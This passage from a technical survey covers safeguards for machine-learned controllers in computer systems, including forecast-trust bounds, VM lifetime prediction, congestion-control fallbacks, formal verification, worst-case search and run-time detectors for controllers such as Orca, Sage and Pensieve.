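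The same mathematics applies to an idle server. In this hypothetical example, keeping the server on costs 1 unit per minute and restarting it costs 100 units. An operator who knew the length of the idle period would keep the server on if the period was shorter than 100 minutes, and otherwise switch it off immediately. The lowest possible cost in units is therefore the number of idle minutes or 100, whichever is smaller.

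Without a forecast, the operator can keep the server on for 99 minutes and switch it off at the start of the 100th. This *break-even rule* never costs more than twice the minimum, and no rule that uses neither a forecast nor random choices can guarantee better. An operator who trusts a forecast completely achieves the minimum cost when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is for a short idle period and the server stays idle for months, the operator leaves it on the whole time, and there is no limit to the waste.

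The rule of Kumar and colleagues lies between these extremes. It uses a trust parameter λ, between 0 and 1, and a restart cost b. If the forecast is at least b minutes, the operator switches the server off at the start of minute λb. If the forecast is shorter, the operator waits until the start of minute b/λ. With λ = 0.5 and b = 100, the switch-off times are minutes 50 and 200. The table compares the costs.

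| Forecast | Actual idle minutes | Trust forecast fully | Break-even rule | λ = 0.5 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1,000 | 100 | 199 | 149 | 100 |
| Long | 50 | 100 | 50 | 149 | 50 |
| Short | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short | 1,000 | 1,000 | 199 | 299 | 100 |

The *consistency* of such a rule is the highest ratio of its cost to the best possible cost when the forecast is exactly right, and its *robustness* is the highest ratio for any forecast, however bad. Kumar and colleagues prove bounds of 1 + λ for consistency and 1 + 1/λ for robustness, which are 1.5 and 3 in the example. The worst rows in the table come very close, at 1.49 and 2.99. A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. Setting λ to 0.1 gives bounds of 1.1 and 11, while setting it to 1 gives the break-even rule, for which both bounds are 2.

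Forecasts are usually a little wrong, and another bound covers this case. If the forecast is off by η minutes and the best possible cost is OPT, the ratio is at most:

(1 + λ) + η / ((1 − λ) × OPT)

For a forecast of 110 minutes and an actual idle period of 90, the rule's cost is 149 and the lowest possible cost is 90, a ratio of 1.66, which is within the bound of 1.94. Kumar and colleagues also show that picking the switch-off time at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, gives a better trade-off. With the same numbers, the bounds on the average cost are about 1.27 and 2.61.

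Kumar and colleagues obtain similar bounds for a processor that must run a set of jobs without knowing how long each will take. One way to get such bounds is to spend, for instance, 80% of the processor's time on the jobs with the shortest predicted lengths and 20% on round-robin, which gives every job an equal turn. Round-robin is the fallback, and because it is always running, the system never has to switch to it. If the predictions are right, the jobs take at most 1.25 times as long as they would under the ideal schedule. Round-robin alone takes at most twice as long as the ideal, so with a fifth of the processor it takes at most ten times as long, even if the predictions are wrong.

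These guarantees hold even if nobody notices that a forecast is wrong, which is a big advantage over a guard that has to detect the error first. Operators still need to monitor the model, because one that is wrong every time could keep costing them three times the best possible amount, while the break-even rule would cost at most twice the best possible amount. The bounds also cover only the costs that the designer included, so if users have to wait while the server restarts, the restart cost of 100 has to reflect that.

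### Correcting a prediction later

A system can also limit the harm from a bad forecast by revising it as evidence arrives. An earlier scheduler called Lifetime Alignment predicted each virtual machine's lifetime only once, when the machine started. Ling and colleagues show how small errors then add up. If 1% of the machines predicted to be short-lived are actually long-lived, a host that receives 70 of them has about an even chance of getting at least one that stays for months and keeps the host from emptying.

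Google's model instead accounts for how long a virtual machine has already been running. In one group of similar machines, the expected lifetime at the start was 0.2 days, because most of them exited quickly. Those still running after one day were expected to run for another four days, and those still running after a week for another ten days. Both NILAS and LAVA use these updated predictions. A prediction typically takes about 9 microseconds, so Borg can repeat it often.

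LAVA adds a correction that does not need the model. It sorts virtual machines into four classes by predicted lifetime: under 1 hour, 1 to 10 hours, 10 to 100 hours, and 100 to 1,000 hours. A newly used host takes the class of its first virtual machine and accepts others of that class until it is over 90% full. After that, LAVA fills gaps only with machines from shorter-lived classes. These run for roughly a tenth as long, so even a fairly large error is unlikely to keep the host occupied longer. When all the original machines have exited, the host moves down a class. If they have not exited by a deadline, at least one prediction was wrong, and the host moves up a class.

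In simulations, NILAS left 1.1 percentage points more hosts empty, and LAVA 1.5 points more, than a version of Lifetime Alignment. Ling and colleagues report detailed production results only for NILAS. In three trials that applied it to half the hosts in a group, the share of empty hosts rose by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 points. In a trial on a whole group, the share rose by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 9.2). The gain is therefore real, but its size varies a lot between groups. NILAS had also been running for about a year on all of Google's hosts for one type of virtual machine, where the share rose by 4 points.

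### Replacing the model with code

Engineers can avoid running a model in production by using one beforehand to write a better rule, as Google does with AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud describes a loop in which language models propose changes to a program, an evaluation scores each new version, and an evolutionary algorithm selects the versions to develop further. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, one of the resulting programs helps Borg schedule work and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

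Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had used AlphaEvolve's algorithms in its data centres, hardware and software over the previous year. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described these algorithms as deployed across critical parts of the company's infrastructure. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to product manager Nawalgaria.

Code has practical advantages over a neural network. Engineers can read it, test each branch, correct a single line and compare it with the version it replaced. They can also use that earlier version as a fallback. Facebook similarly turned a learned policy for video quality into a readable one before using it.

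But readable code can still be wrong. VentureBeat notes that AlphaEvolve's programs can run to hundreds of lines of complicated logic, which makes them harder to review. The search also selects programs by their evaluation score, so the best-scoring program may do badly on anything the score leaves out. And a fixed program does not adapt when the workload changes, so engineers have to monitor its results and repeat the search when they get worse.

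### Testing the fallback

A congestion-control fallback can be unsafe even if it has been in use for years. Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan proved in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* that a family of hand-written methods can leave one sender with almost no capacity while another takes nearly all of it.

The family includes BBR, Vegas and Copa. They keep queues short by watching the round-trip time, and on a steady link they settle into a narrow range of delays. Vegas, for example, adjusts its sending rate to keep a fixed number of its packets in the queue. Four 1,500-byte packets add 0.5 milliseconds of delay at 96 megabits per second and 0.05 milliseconds at 960. An error of 0.45 milliseconds in measuring the delay can therefore change the sending rate by a factor of ten. Real errors are often much larger, because Wi-Fi equipment may hold acknowledgements for tens of milliseconds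 to send them in batches, and the sender cannot distinguish this delay from time spent in a queue.

The theorem covers methods that make no random choices, always use at least some fixed share of a link, and settle into a range of delays no wider than δ. Let D be the largest delay that causes other than the queue can add. If D is more than 2δ, then for any ratio s, however large, there is a network in which one of two senders using the same method gets at least s times the throughput of the other. The proof has three steps:

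1. The method has to work at any link speed but keep its delay within a limited range. Among enough different speeds, there must be two that are very far apart but produce almost the same delay.
2. A single sender would settle at a low rate on the slower link and a high rate on the faster one. By choosing speeds far enough apart, Arun and colleagues make the ratio of these rates at least s.
3. They then put two senders on one link whose capacity is the sum of the two speeds. Extra delays of up to D make one sender see exactly what it would have seen alone on the slow link, and the other what it would have seen on the fast link. Each sends at the corresponding rate and has no reason to change.

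The researchers also produced large imbalances with real implementations on an emulated link of 120 megabits per second. PCC Vivace and PCC Allegro, also in the table, adjust their rate by trying small changes and measuring the results. BBR and both versions of PCC make some random choices, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but they had the same problem.

| Method | Difference between the two senders | Slower sender (Mbit/s) | Faster sender (Mbit/s) |
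|---|---|---|---|
| Copa | One packet had a round trip of 59 ms instead of 60 | 8.8 | 95 |
| BBR | Round trips of 40 and 80 ms | 8.3 | 107 |
| PCC Vivace | One sender received acknowledgements only every 60 ms | 9.9 | 99.4 |
| PCC Allegro | One sender lost 2% of its packets at random | 10.3 | 99.1 |

Cubic, Orca's fallback, keeps growing its window until it loses packets, so it is not in this family. When one receiver in a simulation delayed its acknowledgements, one Cubic sender got 3.2 times the throughput of the other. Arun and colleagues do not count this as starvation, because the faster sender eventually overfills the link and backs off, which gives the slower one a chance to catch up. But Cubic builds long queues and slows down badly on links with random loss. Replacing it with BBR to avoid these problems may introduce a fallback that can starve a sender.

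A monitor that checks only delay and loss could easily miss this, because the starved sender may see normal delays and little or no loss. Engineers should therefore test the fallback under the same difficult conditions as the model, with several senders competing. Trials on real traffic are of limited help. As UT Austin's *"Solving" Congestion Control* points out, they show what rate a sender chose but not what rate it should have chosen, because nobody can see the whole path.

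Arun and colleagues suggest that a method could avoid starvation by letting its delay vary by at least half as much as the delays from other causes. *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (Arun, 2022) adds that a method might limit delay without ever settling into a narrow range, though all the existing ones Arun knew of do settle. *Contracts* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2025) shows that senders in effect use delay or loss to tell each other how much capacity each should take. The choice of signal forces any such design to trade off tolerance of measurement errors, fairness, the amount of congestion and the range of link speeds it supports. An operator therefore has to decide which weaknesses are acceptable in a fallback.

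### Handing over control

Even a good fallback can do badly if it takes over in a bad state. Congestion control is especially prone to this because, unlike most operating-system policies, it depends heavily on history. In the earlier example, suppose the guard switches Orca off when its window is 400 on a path that holds 200. Cubic responds to the loss by cutting the window to 280, which is still too large. A second cut, to 196, brings the window within what the path can hold but leaves the buffer almost full. Cubic then grows the window back towards the size at which it lost packets, so the model's mistake still affects Cubic after the handover.

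Cubic's 30% cut makes sense if Cubic grew the window itself, because the window is then probably only slightly too large. After a jump by a model, the window may be much too large. Restarting from a very small window would be safer for other senders, but it would slow the connection for a while, even if the model's window had been only slightly too large.

*Careful Resume* (Kuhn, Stephan and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard published in May 2026 as RFC 9959, deals with a similar problem. It specifies how a sender can reuse what it learned about a path during an earlier connection instead of slowly discovering the capacity again. In one satellite example, this cut a 5.3-megabyte transfer from 9 seconds to 4. The standard does not involve machine learning, but the saved congestion window is a kind of forecast, and it may be wrong if the route or the other traffic has changed.

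The sender begins with a normal small window and checks that the path looks the same as before. It abandons the saved window if it detects congestion, the saved window is too old, or the round-trip time is half the earlier one or less. If the checks pass, the sender jumps to at most half the saved window and spreads the packets out over a round trip. It then waits for acknowledgements to confirm that the path could carry them. Only one connection at a time may use a saved window, since several simultaneous jumps could overload the link.

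If the sender detects congestion after the jump, it enters a phase called *Safe Retreat*. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with a saved window of 300 packets. The sender has 29 packets in flight when it raises its window to 150 and sends another 121. The network loses the 35th of these. By then the sender has confirmed delivery of 63 packets, the original 29 and 34 of the new ones. The sender then sets its window to half of that, or 31, whereas Cubic's ordinary cut would have left it at 105.

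The window then stays at 31 until the sender has accounted for all the packets from the jump, which gives the queue time to drain. The sender also deletes the saved value so that later connections cannot reuse it. When normal congestion control resumes, the window can grow quickly at first, but only up to a threshold based on how much data got through. BBR has to discard the delivery rates it measured during the retreat. Packets from the failed jump may have pushed other senders' packets out of the queue, so these rates can overstate the sender's fair share.

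A guard for a learned controller could use the same steps. It would base the new window on confirmed deliveries rather than the model's last choice, keep that window until the model's packets had left the network, and discard measurements from that period before giving control to Cubic or BBR. Recovery can take several round trips if many packets were lost, so frequent switching would hurt performance.

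In other systems, the effects of a model's decisions can last much longer. If Google switched off NILAS, Borg would immediately place new virtual machines by the old criteria, but those already running would stay where they were, some of them for months. Borg can move a running virtual machine with an interruption of only seconds, but the move uses capacity on both hosts. In simulations with perfect predictions, Ling and colleagues reduced the number of moves by about 4.5% by moving the longest-lived machines first, so that others could exit on their own in the meantime. If Google had switched off NILAS because its predictions were bad, Borg could not rely on them to choose the order of the moves.

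## Looking for failures and proving properties before deployment

A fallback limits the damage from a bad decision, but engineers would rather find a controller's faults before it carries live traffic. One way is to try to prove that the model's output meets a condition for every input in a stated range. Researchers call a machine-checked proof of this kind a *certificate*, and it rules out only the failures that its condition describes. The other way is to search for the network conditions in which the model performs worst. A search can find failures that nobody thought to describe, but failing to find any doesn't prove that there are none.

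### Interval proofs

The simplest kind of proof takes a range of inputs instead of a single one and works out the range of possible outputs. Consider a hypothetical model that, like Orca's, multiplies Cubic's window by 2^(2a). Its only input is the queueing delay d, scaled from 0 for an empty queue to 1 for the longest delay, and it computes:

a = 0.8 − 1.5d

An engineer wants to prove that the window is always smaller than Cubic's when the delay is high, which requires a to be negative. If d lies between 0.75 and 1, a is highest at d = 0.75, where it equals −0.325, and lowest at d = 1, where it equals −0.7. Both values are negative, so these two calculations prove the property for every delay in that range. The window will be 38% to 64% of Cubic's. If the engineer extends the range down to d = 0.5, a can be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.05, and the proof fails. The property is false at d = 0.5,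 where the window would be 7% larger than Cubic's.

A neural network needs many such calculations. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the most common design, outputs zero if the sum is negative. In *interval propagation*, a program calculates the range of each unit's output, one layer at a time. This is fast, but it treats the units in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose two units both output d, and the next layer computes a by subtracting one output from the other and then subtracting 0.1. The true value of a is always −0.1. But for d between 0.75 and 1, the program calculates a range of −0.25 to 0.25 for the difference. It concludes that a could be as high as 0.15, so it cannot prove that a is negative.

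The usual remedy is to split the range. With five equal pieces, each 0.05 wide, the program finds that a is at most −0.05 in every piece, and the proof succeeds. But five pieces for each of ten inputs make almost ten million combinations. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the number of pieces grows exponentially in the worst case.

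### Proofs over several decisions

Exact solvers avoid loose bounds by working through cases. Each unit either outputs zero or passes on its sum, and once the solver fixes which of the two each unit does, only linear arithmetic remains. The solver returns either an input that breaks the condition, called a *counterexample*, or a proof that none exists.

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool that uses an exact solver to check several decisions in a row. It joins k copies of the neural network, one for each decision, and requires each copy's inputs to be consistent with those of the copy before. For example, Aurora takes the ten most recent measurements of delay and loss, so its next input must contain the latest nine of these and one new measurement. whiRL lets the new measurement take any value in a stated range, so it does not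 need a model of the computer network. A real network can produce only some of the resulting sequences, so a proof also covers the real network, but a counterexample may be impossible in practice.

A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, so whiRL usually looks for a loop of states in which it never does. The table shows the results for Aurora and for Pensieve, which picks the quality of each few-second segment of a streamed video.

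| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | With low delay and no loss, it eventually changes its rate | No violation within 10 steps |
| Aurora | With low delay and no loss, it eventually raises its rate | Failed: it can cut its rate to the minimum and stay there |
| Aurora | With low delay and at least half of all packets lost, it cuts its rate | Failed: it can keep its rate the same |
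| Aurora | If such losses continue, it eventually cuts its rate | No violation within 8 steps; no answer for 9 or 10 |
| Pensieve | If segments arrive quickly, it eventually leaves the lowest quality | Failed at every length tested, from 2 to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | If segments arrive slowly and few are in reserve, it eventually returns to the lowest quality | No violation within 8 steps |

Eliyahu and colleagues also tested DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a cluster of computers. It failed three of its four requirements, including two that prohibit trying to start a job when processors and memory are full. It met the fourth, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this was the requirement on small jobs or the one on large jobs.

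These results do not show that the original controllers have the same faults. The solver could not handle the smooth functions in Aurora's network, so the researchers replaced them and retrained the network. They also made Pensieve and DeepRM always choose the top-ranked action, whereas the originals choose partly at random. Some of the original systems also have hand-written checks that override the model.

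More training did not help Aurora meet more of its requirements. The researchers checked it after each of seven rounds of training. The two requirements that the final version met already held after the first round, and the other two never held. The researchers suspect the rewards are responsible. Pensieve's reward heavily penalises pauses in playback, so Pensieve quickly learned to be cautious on a slow connection but not to use a fast one.

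The main limit on this kind of proof is the number of decisions it covers. In the worst case, a solver must check about 2^n cases for one decision by a network of n units, and about 2^(kn) for k decisions. Aurora's network has only 48 units, but going from one decision to eight raises the worst case from 2^48 to 2^384. Solvers usually do far better. For Aurora's fourth requirement, whiRL took seconds to check up to three decisions and hours to check seven or eight, but had not finished checking nine after a day.

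### Proofs over wide ranges

Most of whiRL's conditions describe very specific situations, such as delay within 1% of its minimum. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) instead tried to cover most of the inputs that a controller might receive. The right action is hard to specify for every input, so they compared the model with itself. Their tool, diffRL, gives two copies of the model slightly different inputs and checks whether the outputs differ unacceptably. For instance, a small rise in measured throughput should not make Pensieve lower the video quality by three or more of its six levels.

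diffRL turns this requirement into six questions, one for each forbidden pair of choices, such as the highest level followed by the lowest. A solver has ten minutes to answer each. When the researchers limited every input to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, the solvers settled most questions. At the full range, many more went unanswered.

Even the middle 80% of each input's range can include only a small share of the possible input combinations. Pensieve's model has 25 inputs, six of which describe the available quality levels. If the other 19 vary independently, the middle 80% of each range contains under 2% of all combinations. It also leaves out extremes, such as an almost empty video buffer, where a bad decision is most likely to interrupt playback.

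Engineers who plan to verify a model have good reason to start with a small one, because smaller models are easier to check. Zangooei and colleagues compared two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters. The two versions earned almost the same reward in training, but verification left about 45% fewer questions unanswered for the smaller one.

The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, a model that divides radio capacity between groups of mobile users. On a lightly loaded network, changing its inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised one group's allocation from 3 of the 30 units to 29. Ordinary testing would probably miss such a narrow jump. However, a model that always gave the same answer would pass every check of this kind and be useless, so the researchers describe these properties as "safety checks, not effectiveness guarantees".

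### Training with a verifier

When a finished model fails a check, an engineer still has to decide what to do. Yang and colleagues therefore made the verifier part of training. They first presented their method in 2024 as C3, and the 2026 version is called *Canopy*. The measurements below are from C3.

They began with two faults in Orca. In the first experiment, they added random errors of up to 5% to the queueing delay that Orca measured. Real measurements can contain errors this large. Orca then sometimes kept its window small even though the measured delay was low, which left much of the link unused. Across the test networks, its use of the available bandwidth fell by up to 18%. In some cases the errors helped by moving Orca away from a bad decision.

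The second experiment used links whose bandwidth changed suddenly and often, without added errors. This produced the run in which Orca kept undoing Cubic's increases to the window, even though the low delay meant the link could have carried more. Yang and colleagues found that Orca may fail to recover once it enters such a state, which they attribute to gaps in its training.

They then wrote down what Orca should have done:

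- **High delay:** if recent queueing delays are all between 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the window must not grow.
- **Low delay:** if they are all between 0 and 0.25, the window must not shrink.
- **Noise:** an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

The first two rules compare the new window with the previous one, not with Cubic's, which makes them harder to satisfy than the rule in the earlier example. Suppose the previous window was 50 packets and Cubic now suggests 100. For delays from 0.75 to 1, the hypothetical model would set a window between 37.9 and 63.7 packets. This is always below Cubic's, but it may be above 50, so the model breaks the high-delay rule. It also breaks the noise rule, because at a delay of 0.5, an error of 5% changes its window by about 5%.

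A training algorithm learns little from a verifier that only reports pass or fail, because an untrained model nearly always fails. C3 instead uses the share of the possible outputs that obey the rule. In the example, the window may change by anything from −12.1 to +13.7 packets. The part of this range at or below zero is 12.1 out of 25.8, so the score is 0.47. For the delay rules, C3 averages the scores for high and low delay. It then combines the result with Orca's usual reward:

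total reward = (1 − λ) × usual reward + λ × verifier's score

Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.25 in their main experiments. Each time the model made a decision in training, they applied interval propagation to a range of delays, split into five pieces, and held the other inputs at their measured values. The model therefore also learned from delays that had not occurred.

To test the result, they ran C3 and Orca on 22 recorded or artificial bandwidth patterns. At each step they split the range of delays into 50 pieces and counted the step as certified only if the proof succeeded for all 50. The ranges in the table span the averages for different groups of networks.

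| Rule | Steps certified for C3 | Compared with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| High delay | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's share |
| Low delay | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's share |
| Noise | 44–70% | Orca's share was under 5% |

The higher scores came with better performance. Under 5% noise, the bandwidth use of the C3 version trained on the noise rule fell by at most 2%. The version trained on the delay rules cut the 95th-percentile queueing delay by 7–38% compared with Orca on links with small buffers, and by 29–78% on links with large ones, but it used 7.5% less bandwidth than Orca on the most variable links with large buffers. A larger λ reduced delays further but left more bandwidth unused. Canopy also did better than Orca in Chen and colleagues' adversarial tests, though by a smaller margin.

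Orca's own training raised its usual reward but lowered its score from the verifier, so designers who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

C3 still has no certificate for a third to a half of its steps. Some of these may be safe decisions that the intervals were too loose to confirm, but others may be real violations. Each certificate also covers only one decision, for a range of delays combined with the throughput and loss measured at that moment. It does not cover the next decision or the same delays with a different loss rate. C3 computes certificates only in training and testing, so it does not block an uncertified action on a live connection. Verification also slowed training to about a fifth of Orca's speed.

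### Searching for the worst case

A search runs the controller on many networks and looks for the one where it does worst. If it simply looks for the lowest performance, it will probably find a link that has stopped working, where no controller could do well. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, look instead for the largest *regret*, which is the gap between the controller's score and the best score that another method achieves in the same conditions:

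R(e) = J(best reference, e) − J(controller, e)

Here e is a scenario, such as a sequence of bandwidths, delays and losses over time, and J is the total score. If the link fails, both scores are low and the regret is small.

ReGuard uses one learned model to test another. Its search model changes the network conditions step by step and is rewarded more when the regret is larger. To measure regret when the target is Sage, ReGuard runs Sage, BBR, Cubic and an older method, NewReno, on separate copies of the same emulated link and compares Sage with the best of the other three. The operator limits the scenarios, for example by setting a maximum loss rate, to keep them realistic.

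ReGuard found scenarios in which three learned controllers, Sage, Pensieve and Park, did 43–64% worse than the reference. Sage's average gap was 64%, compared with 2% in normal conditions. The gap for Park, a load balancer that assigns jobs to servers, was 43%, compared with 0.3%. Randomly chosen conditions produced an average gap of 41% for Sage, so even a crude search would have found a serious problem. For Park, the best alternative to ReGuard found a gap of only 7%.

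When a fast link occasionally lost packets in one scenario, BBR kept sending at close to the link's capacity, but Sage cut back sharply and achieved 94% less throughput. Sage also recovered slowly from changes in bandwidth. When a link fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took 9 seconds to get back to half the earlier size, while BBR took 50 milliseconds. BBR's faster recovery was not necessarily better for every user, because if the link had stayed at 5 megabits per second, a window of 1,000 full-sized packets would have taken over two seconds to drain.

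How bad a failure looks therefore depends on the score. For Sage, Hè and colleagues weighted throughput at 60%, delay at 25% and loss at 15%. They left fairness between competing senders to future work, so their search would miss Sage's unfairness to Cubic senders, which Mazilu and colleagues found.

Park's fault was easier to interpret. In one scenario, a few bursts of large jobs preceded a stream of small ones. Park sent 97% of the small jobs to slow servers, even though at least one fast server was idle for most of that time. A simple rule that picks the server expected to finish first sent 81% of the small jobs to fast servers.

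Hè and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the true worst case can be. Let ẽ be the scenario that the search returns and e* the true worst case. Then:

R(ẽ) ≥ R(e*) − ε − δ(e*)

The first error, ε, is how far the search falls short of the largest regret it could have found with the references it uses. The second, δ, is how far those references fall short of the best possible one in the worst scenario. For example, if the search finds a regret of 50 points, with ε at most 5 and δ at most 3, no scenario within the operator's limits has a regret above 58.

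Nobody knows ε. The theorem assumes a limit on it, but Hè and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove that their search algorithm stays within one. A regret of 50 shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a regret of 2 might mean either that the controller is good or that the search was poor. Regret is also measured relative to the reference algorithms, so if BBR, Cubic and NewReno all do badly on some type of link, Sage can do equally badly there without showing any regret.

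### Correcting the failures

Once ReGuard has found bad scenarios, it compares the controller's action at each step with that of the successful reference. It labels the controller's action as too aggressive, too cautious or acceptable. It then learns short rules from these labels, based on measurements the controller already receives. One rule for Sage applies when losses have just risen into the top 5% of normal values, the round-trip time is in the lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. Sage has probably overreacted in this case, so the rule raises its output by a fixed step, within the usual limits.

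For Pensieve and Park, the rules remove some options, and the system uses the model's highest-ranked option among the rest. If no rule applies, the controller's action is unchanged. The checks are quick. Sage has 10 milliseconds for each decision and normally uses 41% of that time, compared with about 50% when the rules are added.

The first set of rules shrank the gaps by 85% for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park on scenarios that ReGuard had not used to learn the rules. The rules also slightly improved performance in normal conditions. The researchers then repeated the search against the protected controllers and added the new failures to the training data. After three rounds, the average gap the search could find for Sage had fallen from 64% to 4%.

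This last figure probably overstates the protection, because the same search was used to find the failures and evaluate the repair. Results varied widely on scenarios from other search methods, which are a fairer test. The rules closed 90% and 99% of Sage's gap on two such sets. On scenarios from a method called Indago, they closed only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's. Some of Sage's rules also make it send faster, and the tests did not measure fairness. An operator should check how those rules affect other senders before using them.

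Retraining the controllers did worse. The researchers trained each controller further on the difficult scenarios, and also tried a published method that gradually makes the training conditions harder. In the scenario where Sage had lost 94% of the throughput, retraining recovered only part of it, and Sage became slower on a test where it had previously done well. In normal conditions, retraining increased the gap by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park, and about fifteenfold for Sage.

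The main reason is that a neural network uses the same weights for every decision. A change that makes Sage more aggressive after a loss also affects how it behaves on a healthy link, whereas a rule acts only when its conditions hold. The comparison may also have favoured the rules, because the researchers based them on what BBR and the other references had done right. They retrained Sage on recordings of itself in the difficult scenarios, where it had mostly done the wrong thing.

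C3 shows that training can improve behaviour in bad conditions with a modest drop in average performance. It uses the verifier's score alongside the usual reward throughout training, whereas these attempts added a set of difficult cases at the end.

### Whether a proof needs a model of the network

Hè and colleagues argue that formal proofs are impractical for a system like Sage. To prove anything about its throughput, engineers would have to describe its neural network, how Linux spaces out packets, when acknowledgements arrive and the state of every queue over hundreds of round trips. In the May 2026 version of the paper, they add that any simplification might hide the true worst case. They also object that Canopy depends on rules specific to congestion control, so it does not carry over to other tasks.

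Researchers who build verifiers respond to the first point that a proof about a single decision covers every input in the stated range, however the network produced it. Zangooei and colleagues add that including input combinations that never occur does not weaken a proof. It can only cause false alarms, which engineers can remove by narrowing the range. whiRL applies the same principle to several decisions by letting the next measurement take any value. On the second point, Yang and colleagues say their method works for any learned component if engineers can state a rule about its inputs and outputs. Engineers would still have to write new rules for each task.

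This answer is sound for individual decisions but does not cover performance over time. Sage's slow recovery lasted 9 seconds, or about 900 decisions at one every 10 milliseconds, while whiRL could not finish checking nine decisions for one of Aurora's requirements. Rules about single decisions could miss the problem entirely. C3's low-delay rule requires only that the window not shrink. A controller that added one packet every tenth of a second would satisfy it at every step and still waste most of a fast link. Marzari and colleagues note more generally that a policy can pass a check at every step while small errors build up into a failure.

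A search measures the whole 9 seconds but could easily miss the jump in CMARS, which occurs only with a particular combination of inputs and a tiny change. Engineers can therefore use proofs for simple rules that must hold at every decision, and a search for losses that build up over time. They may also be able to combine the two. Eliyahu and colleagues note that a proof could cover a controller together with the hand-written rules that override it. ReGuard's rules are comparisons with fixed thresholds, which such solvers can handle.

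Proofs and discovered failures apply only to the version of the model that engineers tested. When Zangooei and colleagues checked Pensieve at successive points in its training, some requirements they had proved at one point failed at a later one. Engineers who retrain a controller therefore have to repeat the proofs and the search for failures before releasing it.

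## Deciding at run time when to stop using the model

Tests and proofs before release cannot cover every condition a learned component will meet, so its guard also needs a rule for switching to the fallback at run time. The rule uses something the guard can measure, usually one of the signals in this table.

| Signal | When it can warn | What it misses | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs unlike the training data | Before the model acts | Mistakes on familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well |
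| Disagreement among copies of the model | Before the model acts | Mistakes that all the copies make | Several actions that are equally good |
| Bad results | After the harm has begun | Harm that nobody measures | Conditions in which the fallback would do no better |

In a video player, for example, a monitor that counts pauses can react only after the viewer has seen one, but a detector that measures connection speed may react while the player still has 20 seconds of video buffered.

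### Three detectors in a video player

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tested both kinds of early warning on the video controller Pensieve. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that picks the quality of each segment according to how much video is buffered.

The novelty detector examines only the inputs. After each segment, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the last ten download speeds and combines the five latest pairs into one sample. It then classifies the sample as familiar or unfamiliar using a *one-class support vector machine*, a method that draws a boundary around most of the training data. After three unfamiliar samples in a row, the player switches to Buffer-Based. Each sample covers 14 downloads, or about a minute of video, so the detector may be slow to detect a change.

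The action detector compares five copies of Pensieve, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each copy gives a probability to each quality level. The detector discards the two copies furthest from the average and calculates the disagreement among the other three:

U = KL(p₁, p̄) + KL(p₂, p̄) + KL(p₃, p̄)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the copies' probabilities, p̄ is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the copies' probabilities are identical, U is 0. If there are three levels and each copy assigns 90% to a different level and 5% to each of the other two, U is about 2.1.

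The value detector uses a single Pensieve policy and five networks that each predict the policy's future reward. It again discards two predictions and measures how far the rest lie from their average. Both disagreement detectors switch to Buffer-Based if the variance of the disagreement over the last five segments stays above a threshold for a set number of segments. Because the rule uses the variance, strong but steady disagreement would not trigger it.

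A detector can look safe by using the fallback most of the time. To compare the three fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds of the disagreement detectors so that all three guarded versions performed equally well in familiar conditions. They used six sets of network speeds. Two were recorded on real networks, a 3G network in Norway and a 4G network in Belgium, and four were generated from probability distributions. They trained on each set and tested on all six, which gave 6 matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. The score rewarded high quality and penalised pauses and changes in quality.

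In all six matched tests, Pensieve did best, Buffer-Based did worst, and the guarded versions came in between. The guards therefore reduced performance somewhat even when Pensieve was working well. In the mismatched tests, Buffer-Based usually beat Pensieve, which sometimes did worse than choosing the quality at random.

All three detectors improved Pensieve's mean, median and worst scores in the mismatched tests. Novelty detection had the highest mean and the highest worst score, while value disagreement had the highest best score. Action disagreement had a slightly higher median than the others, but a few very low scores brought its mean below that of random choice.

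Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies of Pensieve disagreed even in familiar conditions because they had learned different but equally good policies. The detector based on their disagreement needed a loose threshold to match the other detectors in those conditions, so it missed real trouble. The value networks avoid this problem because they all assess the same policy.

Copies can also differ much more in unfamiliar conditions than their training results suggest. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), 16 versions of the congestion controller Aurora all did well in training, but only 7 could handle very heavy packet loss at the start of a connection. Following the majority would therefore be risky.

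Novelty detection was also the fastest method to train and run. Training took under 8 seconds, compared with about 8 hours for each copy of Pensieve and 4 hours for each value network. Each check took 0.5 milliseconds, compared with 3 or 4 for the other two methods. All three are fast enough for a decision every few seconds, but not for LinnOS, which has only microseconds. The study covered one controller and one video. Two of the artificial sets differ only in scale, so the 30 mismatched pairs are less varied than they might appear.

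### When unfamiliar inputs are harmless

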